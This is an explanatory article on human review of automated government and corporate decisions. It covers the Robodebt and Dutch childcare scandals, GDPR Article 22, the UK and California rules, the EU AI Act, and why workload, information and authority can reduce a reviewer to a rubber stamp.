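# Human-in-the-loop oversight of automated decisions, and why it can be tokenistic

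## Why laws put a person into automated decisions

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people, or scores people to inform those decisions. Some apply a few fixed rules that a programmer wrote. Others use machine learning, in which a computer derives rules from statistical patterns in past data. Welfare agencies use them to check claims, lenders to decide who gets a loan, employers to screen job applications, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

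Many laws permit automated decisions only if a person stays involved. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State allows agencies to base high-impact decisions on facial recognition only with "meaningful human review". *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and uses the term "human oversight" for their shared requirement of human judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision.

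When a parent applies for benefits to help with living costs, software might compare the application with tax records and earlier claims, and score the risk that something in it is wrong. A caseworker then looks at the file and the score and signs off a decision to pay or refuse. The caseworker is a human in the loop, someone who takes part in each decision before it takes effect. If the software paid and refused claims by itself while a supervisor watched the results and could step in, the supervisor would be a human on the loop.

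In *Humans in the Loop*, law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define a human in the loop as anyone "involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm". This includes some people whom others would place on the loop. The definition doesn't require that person to be effective, so a caseworker who signs every file unread still qualifies. They left this requirement out on purpose because, in their view, the law regularly puts people into automated processes without making sure that they can do anything useful.

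### One scandal without caseworkers and one with them

An official who misreads a rule mishandles only their own cases, but the same mistake in software affects every claimant at once. Software can also reproduce prejudice from its designers or its data. It keeps applying a rule to cases its writers didn't foresee, and the person affected may find no one to hear an objection. All of these harms occurred in two benefits scandals, in Australia and the Netherlands.

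Australia's Robodebt scheme, piloted from 2015, tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services compared the income recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, often a whole year, and treated the result as actual fortnightly income. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses the job, and correctly declares no income while on benefit from January to June. Averaging turns this into A$500 in every fortnight of the year, so the student appears to owe money for the months without work. The law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income, so the method was unlawful as well as inaccurate. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) point out in *The flawed algorithm at the heart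 of Robodebt* that the algorithm was a simple set of rules with no machine learning, and that its harms were predictable from the start.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that settled nothing, required the employer to supply pay details. The official inquiry, whose overview is reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), found that the new scheme aimed to reduce this human involvement and preferably eliminate it. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online. From September 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process. The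 government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019, and later refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

According to The Canberra Times' *DHS resists calls to restore staff to robo debt program*, critics blamed the errors on the removal of people from the debt-raising process and wanted staff brought back. The department replied that its clients needed to provide the right data. The inquiry later partly agreed with the critics. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes its finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

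Yet the department had also run a manual version in 2015, in which staff did the online platform's work, and they still raised debts from the tax data when a recipient did not reply. Only about 40 per cent of recipients in the pilots made contact. A caseworker bound by the averaging rule would also have produced the student's false debt, only more slowly. The earlier compliance officers were useful because they could question the tax figure and obtain better evidence. Others objected, with little effect. In-house lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and a review tribunal set aside individual debts, but the department corrected those cases and otherwise continued as before. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore asked for more than human involvement. It recommended a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, business rules open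 to expert scrutiny, and a body with power to audit automated decisions.

Caseworkers were still involved in decisions during the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In 2013, the tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model" to score applications for childcare benefit. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes it as a self-learning algorithm that included the factor "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", which gave applicants of other nationalities higher risk scores. When an applicant received a high score, payments were suspended immediately and a civil servant investigated, without being able to see what information the score was based on. The civil servant could label the parent a fraudster for even a slight mistake. If a childcare contract was missing a signature, the authorities could take back everything they had paid. Parents who asked what was wrong with their paperwork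 often got no answer.

The reviewers also worked for tax authorities that had reason not to want many acquittals, because they had to show that fraud detection brought in enough money to cover its costs. When a parent with the fraud label owed more than €3,000, the authorities by default added a label of deliberate intent or gross negligence, without any check, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. Tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations, and the cabinet fell over the affair in 2021. (Compensation figures are a poor guide to the exact number. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports on a newspaper investigation which found that the finance ministry had paid at least 20,000 people who were not victims.) Amnesty International treats the algorithm as a small part of the affair compared with harsh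 rules and officials who ignored warnings. Still, a law requiring manual review of high scores would have added nothing, since civil servants were already reviewing them.

### The promise of review and the tension inside it

Human review is meant to combine the consistency of software with the discretion of a caseworker, and both are reasonable things to want. Two claimants with the same income and household should get the same answer, whichever office handles the claim and on whatever day, and software is good at this. But a claimant whose employer pays three months of late wages at once may look too well off for support, and a caseworker can ask about the payment and find out what happened.

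Green sees the problem in street-level bureaucracies, political scientists' term for the courts, schools, police forces and welfare offices whose front-line staff apply public policy to individuals. Michael Lipsky, who studied these staff, said they face an "essential paradox". They should treat everyone equally by following rules fixed in advance, but also use discretion to respond to each person's circumstances. The more strictly they follow the rules, the less discretion they can use.

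Say a caseworker at the benefits office excuses a late form because the claimant was in hospital. Another claimant who was also in hospital loses the money because a different caseworker did not ask. The agency could list hospital stays as a permitted reason for departing from the software's recommendation, but that would add one more rule and leave caseworkers no freer to deal with situations nobody listed. Or it could let caseworkers depart from the recommendation whenever they see fit, but that would bring back the variation between caseworkers that it bought the software to remove. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, doubts that the rightness of a decision should depend on "the lottery of which human reviewer one gets".

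Human review can still be worthwhile. Offices have always had to balance rules against discretion, and Green accepts that no balance is objectively correct. A statute that merely adds a caseworker leaves that choice to whoever writes the office procedures. They will make it by listing the permitted reasons for an override or setting the number of files each person must close in a day.

The hope of combining human and machine strengths also assumes that the software performs well. Green cites studies in which algorithms made policy-relevant predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants, but also several systems in criminal justice, education, policing and welfare with notably high error rates. When a system is that unreliable, it gives the caseworker little useful help and many errors to correct.

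### Nine jobs for the person in the loop

Correcting mistakes is only one thing a legislator might want the caseworker to do. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles a human can play, and complain that lawmakers who require a human rarely say which roles they have in mind.

- Corrective: the person fixes wrong, ill-fitting or biased outputs, like the doctor who knows that a patient will refuse the blood transfusion on which a risk estimate depends.
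- Resilience: the person takes over or stops the system when it breaks down, like the pilot of a plane whose autopilot has put it into a dive.
- Justificatory: the person gives reasons for a decision, like the official who explains why a prisoner did not get parole.
- Dignitary: the person's involvement shows respect for whoever the decision affects, like the judge who passes sentence even though software might predict reoffending better.
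- Accountability: the person answers for the result, like the physician who takes advice from diagnostic software but keeps legal responsibility for the treatment.
- Stand-in: the person's presence is proof that somebody has done something about the risks, like a caseworker whose initials on the file satisfy an auditor.
- Friction: the person slows things down, like a trader who must approve each order that a high-speed trading program proposes.
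- Warm body: the person keeps a job, like a driver who stays in the cab of a self-driving truck.
- Interface: the person links the system to its users, like the tax adviser who enters a client's details into specialist software and translates the result.

One person can fill several of these roles at once, and the roles need different powers. A caseworker who is there to correct errors must be able to change the outcome. One who is there to justify decisions must understand how the software reached its result, but does not need the power to change it. One who is there to take the blame may need neither that understanding nor that power.

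A caseworker can therefore do well in one role and fail in another. A caseworker who telephones every rejected claimant, listens patiently and explains the decision in plain words, but cannot change it, does good work in the interface role and perhaps in the dignitary one. The same caseworker corrects no errors. Crootof and colleagues cite other scholars' example of a motor vehicle department clerk who answers every complaint with "that's all the computer will let me do", and who has no power over the result but can still be blamed for it.

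The conflict can also run the other way. Keeping doctors in the loop to protect their jobs may harm patients if their involvement makes decisions worse, and a legislator might knowingly accept a less accurate process for the sake of dignity. Crootof and colleagues consider that trade debatable but possibly worthwhile. They object to presenting one purpose as another, as when a profession defends its jobs by claiming to catch errors. Nobody can judge whether a reviewer has succeeded until the purpose of the review is stated.

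### Three complaints behind the word "tokenistic"

Critics often call human review tokenistic, but they use the word for at least three different complaints. A finding that supports one may have no bearing on the others.

The simplest complaint is that the person does not really review. The caseworker signs without reading, or reads but lacks the information or authority to act on it. Dutch civil servants who saw a high score without the reasons for it could hardly have assessed it, whatever else they looked at in the file. Clyde makes a similar point about social media moderators, who handle posts that software selects for them and tick boxes that match company policy, under pressure to go faster. The evidence for this complaint is in the working conditions: how long each file takes, what appears on the screen, whether the caseworker can change the outcome, and what happens to one who does.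 A low rate of overrides proves little by itself, because a caseworker who carefully reviews very accurate software will also rarely override it.

Another complaint is that decisions are no better even when the caseworker studies every file. Careful people miss errors and overturn correct outputs. To test this, investigators have to compare the software's decisions with and without a caseworker on claims whose right answers they already know, because watching the caseworker work would not show whether the decisions improved. Green finds the research mostly discouraging and concludes that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies expect of them.

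Michigan provides a rough comparison of decisions made with and without human review. Its unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and, if they did not respond, to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44 per cent were wrong, which is still a dreadful error rate. The reviewers probably helped, although the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest.

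The remaining complaint is that having a human reviewer may lead an agency, a court or the public to accept a bad system. Green argues that oversight rules give a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies escape responsibility for the harm. Green would rather have agencies justify a system in public before they adopt it. Clyde suspects that companies can get around the GDPR's limits by setting up a review department instead of asking whether they should use the technology at all. Human review could make a bad system more acceptable even where the review works fairly well. Michigan settled a class action by promising to involve a human in every finding of fraud. That may well have spared many people a false accusation, but it may also have made the state more comfortable with automated fraud detection than an error rate of 44 per cent would warrant.

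To support this complaint, a critic has to show that somebody would have acted differently without a reviewer to point to. Relevant evidence could include purchasing records and the reasons that courts and legislators give for approving a system. Robodebt left similar evidence, although the reassurance there came from an outside investigation of the scheme, not from caseworkers. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the Australian government, concluded that the scheme's business rules accurately captured the legal requirements. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* recounts how ministers and officials then cited that conclusion as proof of legality to journalists, opposition politicians, welfare groups and a Senate committee, while the department continued income averaging for more than two years.

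## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Green surveyed 41 policies: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, agency policies and court rulings about two controversial kinds of American risk assessment tool. Twenty of the 41 restrict "solely" automated decisions. Fourteen require that a human keep discretion over the outcome, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green found the documents by searching recent legislation, academic work and news coverage, so the counts don't measure how common each approach is worldwide.

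All 20 documents that restrict "solely" automated decisions are laws or bills, and many follow the GDPR. Kenya and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda permit them but require protections for the people affected. Twelve of these policies expressly let a person request human review after a decision. Green doubts that this helps much, because the person must request the review after already being harmed and may not know that the right exists. Even if the review succeeds, a family may have gone months without a benefit.

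The 14 documents that emphasise discretion include Canada's directive on automated decisions, but ten concern the American risk tools and often come from the people who sell or run the software. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS tool to predict whether defendants will be arrested again, encourages staff to override its scores where appropriate. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which scores families reported for child neglect, stresses that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions". Indiana's supreme court accepted risk scores in sentencing because it trusted trial judges to give them appropriate weight, and Wisconsin's reasoned similarly in *State v. Loomis*. But this discretion allows a judge to ignore a score without imposing any duty to check it.

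The seven documents that call for "meaningful" input come closest to describing what the reviewer must do. None defines the term precisely, but Green finds three common elements in them. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the system, understand how it reaches its results, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the output.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the way around it

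Article 22 is the model for most of the laws on "solely" automated decisions. A lawyer applying it would go through these steps:

1. Does the decision have legal effects for a person, or affect the person in a similarly significant way? Stopping a benefit does, and the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Recommending a film does not.
2. Does the decision rest solely on automated processing? If it doesn't, Article 22 does not apply and the analysis stops here.
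3. If it does, is there an exception? The organisation may go ahead if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.
4. Has the organisation provided the safeguards? Where it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.
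5. Does the decision use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity? If so, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

A literal reading of Article 22 creates a loophole. Suppose a company's software rejects 5,000 job applicants a month. The company needs an exception to the ban on solely automated decisions, and it will usually have to offer each applicant a human who can reconsider the rejection. But if it pays somebody to click "confirm" on the whole list every Friday, then under that reading a human has taken part and Article 22 no longer applies. The applicants lose their right to human intervention and are worse off than if the company had no reviewer.

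Like Clyde, Green thinks such rules may encourage organisations to add superficial oversight. The rules also do not cover many of the systems that have caused public anger, because a human usually already makes the final decision in criminal justice and child welfare.

### How regulators and courts narrowed the gap

The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, wrote in its 2018 guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under this guidance, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the software's results without influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidance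 does not bind courts, so it remained open whether judges would agree.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a related arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. After a lender refused an applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA explained only its general method, and argued that it supplied information while the lenders made the decisions.

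The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every consumer loan application when the score was inadequate. The judges worried about a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would not have to. They also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it protects people even if they have never invoked it.

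The ruling shifts the focus from whether a human was present to how far the output determined the result, but it sets no threshold. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 people with a low score surely draws strongly on it, but it is unclear whether a bank that refuses 65 does. The ruling also mainly concerns the company that produces the score, and gives little guidance on what the bank's own employee has to do.

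The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had come closer to that question in April 2023, in cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had dismissed drivers after its software flagged possible fraud, and said that employees in a specialist risk team had made the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges found that the human involvement was not much more than a symbolic act, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to give drivers meaningful information about the fraud scores and earnings profiles it used to allocate work automatically. The Uber judgment probably matters more than SCHUFA for tokenistic review, because the judges did not simply accept that the risk team had done any reviewing.

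A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 and for not informing drivers properly. The French regulator, CNIL, which had received the drivers' complaint, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations counted as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority therefore did not have to judge the quality of any human review. Uber has appealed, and there is no final court decision yet, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports Uber's reply that people take part in these decisions today. A regulator handling a complaint about the current arrangement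 would have to examine what those people do.

### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The existing text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with listed exceptions. The Commission's version would instead state when organisations may make such decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects to this move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

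The exceptions would stay much the same, but the one for contracts would become easier to use. A bank that automates lending must currently argue that automation is necessary for the contract, and a critic can reply that an employee could have made the decision. Under the Commission's wording, the exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, has resisted part of this. Its first draft appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. Its later draft of 21 May (Council of the EU, 2026) again refers to a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But the preamble still provides that a controller (the organisation responsible for using the data) may automate a decision that a human could also take. Neither the Commission's wording nor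 the May draft defines meaningful human involvement.

The EU governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and must next negotiate with the European Parliament (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The privacy group noyb has counted more than 1,000 amendments proposed in Parliament to the package's data protection and ePrivacy parts (noyb, *Ranking*). A coalition was still appealing to legislators on 19 November (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the governments and Parliament agree.

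### Britain and California define the reviewer

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a test that previously came from regulators' guidance and is now statute. Anyone assessing the involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, as in credit scoring.

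The statute does not define meaningful involvement, so guidance from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, still matters. In 2020 the office warned, in a passage Green quotes, that a decision does not fall outside Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it". It also expected reviewers to weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to override it. This guidance was written for the old Article 22, but the new statutory test uses the same idea. Article 22D also lets the government specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count, so ministers could make the test stricter or looser without a new act.

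The British reform loosened the rules for decisions that fail the test. Article 22B keeps tight limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data. For most others, an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions, only an ordinary legal basis for using the data and the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British organisations therefore have less reason to add a token reviewer, because they can usually automate openly, but the people affected lose the stronger protection of a general prohibition.

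California gives a fuller definition. The state's privacy agency issued rules on "automated decisionmaking technology", meaning technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business has human involvement only if the human decision-maker does all of the following:

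- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A reviewer who merely signs the decision does not meet the legal test. Neither does one who understands the score but sees nothing else, or one who studies the whole file but needs a manager's permission to depart from the score.

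But a Californian business that meets the test is exempt from the rules altogether. It does not have to notify people in advance, let them opt out or answer their questions about how the technology works. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, for instance by producing a score used as a key factor, but the agency dropped this in 2025. A competent employee who looks at everything and almost always agrees with the software probably satisfies the final version, even if their judgement adds nothing.

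### New York City's hiring law

New York City provides evidence of what can happen when an organisation decides for itself whether its human reviewers have enough discretion. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to software that scores or classifies job candidates. Employers that use such software must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool.

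These duties apply only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decision-making. The city's rules recognise three such cases: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgement. An employer can therefore say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several and conclude that it has nothing to audit. Outsiders would find this claim hard to disprove, since few recruiters write down how much weight they gave each factor.

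For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Both figures are under 5 per cent, but the other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law didn't apply because their recruiters had enough discretion. The researchers chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell these cases apart from a violation.

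Some of the silence was probably non-compliance. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that an audit of the city's enforcement had found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies. The city's own review of the same companies had found one. But weak enforcement and a generous exemption make each other worse. To prove a violation, an inspector first has to establish what the recruiters were thinking when they made their decisions.

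### What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, avoids this problem for many systems. Its duties depend mostly on what the system is for, so adding a reviewer does not normally release anyone from them. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, eligibility for public benefits and credit scoring. Systems that do not materially influence a decision are exempt, unless they profile people. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

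Article 14 mainly governs how the provider designs the system. Its first paragraph requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, with suitable interface tools. The second sets the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

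The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
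- intervene in its operation or halt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more detailed than anything in the GDPR, but it sets out what the overseer must be able to do without requiring that the oversight achieve any particular result. The provider must make it possible to override an output, but Article 14 does not oblige the overseer to override one that is wrong. A provider might try to address automation bias with a paragraph in the manual, although an overseer who knows about the bias may still not resist it. The Act also does not require a human to review every decision, and for some uses a supervisor who watches the running system could be enough.

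The fifth paragraph is stricter because it requires human action in each case. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is meant to prevent one person's mistake from being decisive. But EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of these systems, so the exception could cover much of the systems' use.

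Article 26 is about the deployer. The parts that affect human review most are these:

- The deployer must take appropriate measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions, which have to describe the oversight measures.
- It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support.
- It remains free to organise its own staff and resources in carrying out the provider's measures.
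- It must monitor the system, suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents.
- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.
- It must tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make decisions about them or to assist with such decisions.

(Under Article 27, some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start.)

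"Necessary support" is probably the most useful phrase here for a reviewer with too many files, because a regulator could take it to include time. The provider's instructions could also help. If the provider wrote in them that a careful review takes ten minutes, a deployer that allowed one minute would find it hard to claim it was following them. But providers may be reluctant to write this because it would make their software look expensive to use.

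None of these duties yet applies to the uses in Annex III. They were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, which are supposed to give companies a recognised way to comply. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the EU has only given itself more time. Someone who wants stronger oversight could make the same complaint, since the delay leaves the words "competence", "authority" and "support" as vague as before.

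### A rejected loan with a clerk's signature

Say an applicant asks a bank for a €10,000 loan. The bank's own software gives a score of 580, below the cut-off of 600, because a debt the applicant has repaid still appears as unpaid. A clerk sees the name, the score and a button marked "confirm". The clerk clicks it after a few seconds and signs the refusal letter. The clerk cannot open the credit record, and only a manager can approve a loan below the cut-off.

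The refusal significantly affects the applicant, so under the GDPR the bank has to argue that the clerk made the decision. That argument fails under the Working Party's guidance because the clerk had no real influence. The refusal is therefore solely automated, and it is unlawful unless the bank has an exception. The bank would probably argue that automation is necessary for the contract because it receives too many applications for staff to handle. If that succeeds, the applicant can still ask for someone who is able to reconsider the refusal, and can tell them about the repaid debt. If an outside agency had produced the score and the bank drew strongly on it, the agency's scoring would also be an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling.

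The applicant sees only a signed letter. A bank that believes its clerk counts as a decision-maker won't tell the applicant about any automated decision, so the applicant may never learn that they have a right they could use. Nobody looks at what was on the clerk's screen until someone complains or a regulator investigates.

In Britain the clerk's involvement would almost certainly not be meaningful either. But the bank would not need to show that automation was necessary if it had an ordinary legal basis and used no sensitive data. It would have broken the law mainly by failing to tell the applicant about the automated decision and offer a way to contest it. It could fix this without changing the clerk's job, by sending a letter that does both and having a qualified employee handle the replies.

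If the clerk can open the record, has the authority to approve the loan and spends 20 minutes on the file, but overlooks the repaid debt and refuses the loan, the decision is no longer solely automated in either jurisdiction. The applicant then loses the specific right to a second human look but keeps the general right to have inaccurate data corrected. The applicant may therefore be worse off after a careful but mistaken review than after an openly automated refusal with a good appeal process.

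The AI Act would treat the two clerks' employers differently. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as high-risk, and such scoring stays high-risk regardless of who signs the letter. Once the duties apply, the provider must supply an interface that lets a human interpret and override the score. If the bank relies on the first clerk for oversight, it breaks Article 26, because that clerk has no authority to depart from the result. The bank must also tell the applicant that it used the system, even if the software only assisted a human, which would help with the uninformative letter.

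The bank does not have to meet any of these duties yet. If it puts the software into service before December 2027 and nobody changes the design significantly, they may not apply to it after that date either. With the second clerk, the bank would probably comply, even though the applicant would still not get the loan. The Act does not set a minimum time for reviewing each file or a share of the software's errors that a reviewer must catch.

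## How workload, information and authority turn review into a formality

A reviewer can change outcomes only with enough time for each case, information beyond the software's output, authority to depart from that output, and an employer who doesn't discourage doing so. A clerk with an hour for every file still can't correct a score that only a manager may change, and the manager can't tell whether the score is wrong if the screen shows nothing else.

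Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. They want organisations to check whether reviewers have the time, evidence, expertise, authority and protection to disagree, instead of counting completed reviews, and the check on time takes little more than simple arithmetic.

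### Fifty seconds a case

Suppose a benefits agency's software makes 2,000 recommendations a day, and four reviewers each spend seven hours a day on them. Together they have 28 hours, or about 50 seconds a case. In that time a reviewer has to open the file, read it, reach a view and record it. If a proper review takes ten minutes, 2,000 of them take about 333 hours, and the agency needs 48 reviewers.

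A reviewer might clear an easy file in ten seconds and use the time saved on a hard one, so the average time per file can mislead. But this works only if the reviewer can recognise the hard files. A claimant whose employer paid three months of late wages at once looks just like a claimant with a high income until somebody asks about the payment.

The agency could also keep its four reviewers and give them fewer files. If they spent ten minutes on each case, they could review 168 a day, about one in twelve, and the agency would openly automate the rest. This may well catch more errors than glancing at all 2,000, depending on how the agency picks the 168. But a law that requires only that a human take part in each decision encourages the agency to have reviewers glance at every case instead.

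Kasneci and Kasneci recommend minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions. With a budget of ten minutes, the agency would at least have to account for the cost of 48 reviewers before it buys the software. Reviewers might still not use the ten minutes well, and a reviewer who sees only the score would spend most of that time waiting.

### What the reviewer sees and what disagreement costs

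A reviewer who sees only the data the software used can catch processing errors, such as a rule applied to the wrong claimant. To find out that the data are wrong or incomplete, the reviewer needs another source, such as a payslip, a medical record or the claimant's own account. Robodebt's earlier compliance officers could obtain such evidence, but a reviewer with 50 seconds doesn't have time to, even with a telephone. A heavy workload therefore also limits what a reviewer can know.

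Reviewers may have the authority to reject a recommendation, but using it can take much longer than confirming. Suppose confirming takes one click, while rejecting requires a written explanation and a manager's signature, which take five minutes in all. Each of the four reviewers has 500 cases a day. A reviewer who rejects 50 recommendations spends 250 of the day's 420 minutes on paperwork and has about 23 seconds for each of the other 450 cases. A colleague who confirms everything has about 50 seconds per case and can easily meet the daily target.

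The agency may have a good reason for the form. It wants similar claimants to get similar answers, and a written reason lets somebody check the departure later. It could ask for a reason whichever way the reviewer decides. That would make agreeing and disagreeing equally laborious, but it would take far more staff time. Or it could lower the daily target for reviewers who find many errors. If it does neither, agreeing is the least work for the reviewer, whatever the file contains.

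### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, coined the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are essentially automated but include a human as a rubber stamp. Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising them:

- The person has little time for the task.
- The person lacks the qualifications to do it.
- The person carries heavy legal liability if it goes wrong, which suggests that the organisation wants somebody to blame.
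- The person gets little support, for instance with disturbing material or long periods of concentration.
- The person has to adapt to the system, when the system should serve the person.
- The person can't see all the relevant information.
- The person lacks authority to change decisions, or hardly ever does so.

Most items on the list are matters of degree, and Wagner sets no thresholds. But an inspector could check most of the list using rotas, screenshots and job advertisements, without having to establish what anyone was thinking.

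Facebook's outsourced content moderators, as Wagner describes them, meet several of the criteria. Software selected the posts, partly by counting complaints, and poorly paid workers with no legal training had a few seconds to judge each one. Other software then checked their answers for consistency. Wagner suspects that the company employed them partly to do work it could not yet automate and partly to give the impression that humans were in charge.

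Some police forces use software to search airline passenger records for likely criminals, and officers at the border decide whom to stop. Wagner cites a Frontex figure that border guards have an average of 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate, and doubts that officers get much longer to assess a tip from the software. Officers can in theory ignore a tip, but Wagner considers it highly unlikely that they do. That judgement rests partly on conversations with people who know the field, which are weaker evidence than a count of ignored tips would be.

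Wagner explains that officers follow the software's recommendations because the police use the search results to find out whether it picks the right people. If officers searched only the passengers they personally found suspicious, the force would never learn how often the software was right about the others. An organisation can therefore have a good reason to want its staff to follow every recommendation, but it should then stop describing them as a check on individual decisions. Wagner would apply the rules for full automation to such systems. The EU's data protection authorities had already taken a similar view in their GDPR guidance, and British law has since adopted a similar one.

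### People who only appear to decide

The person affected usually can't see any of this. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) therefore distinguishes whether a human has meaningful influence over a case from whether it looks that way from outside. The combinations give four types of system, shown here with an example of each.

| | A human really has influence | No human really has influence |
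|---|---|---|
| **A human seems to have influence** | Manifest humanity: a judge hears a case and rules on it | Skeuomorphic humanity: a chatbot that customers take for an employee |
| **No human seems to have influence** | Faux automation: a "self-driving" delivery robot that a remote worker steers | Full automation: a lottery draw |

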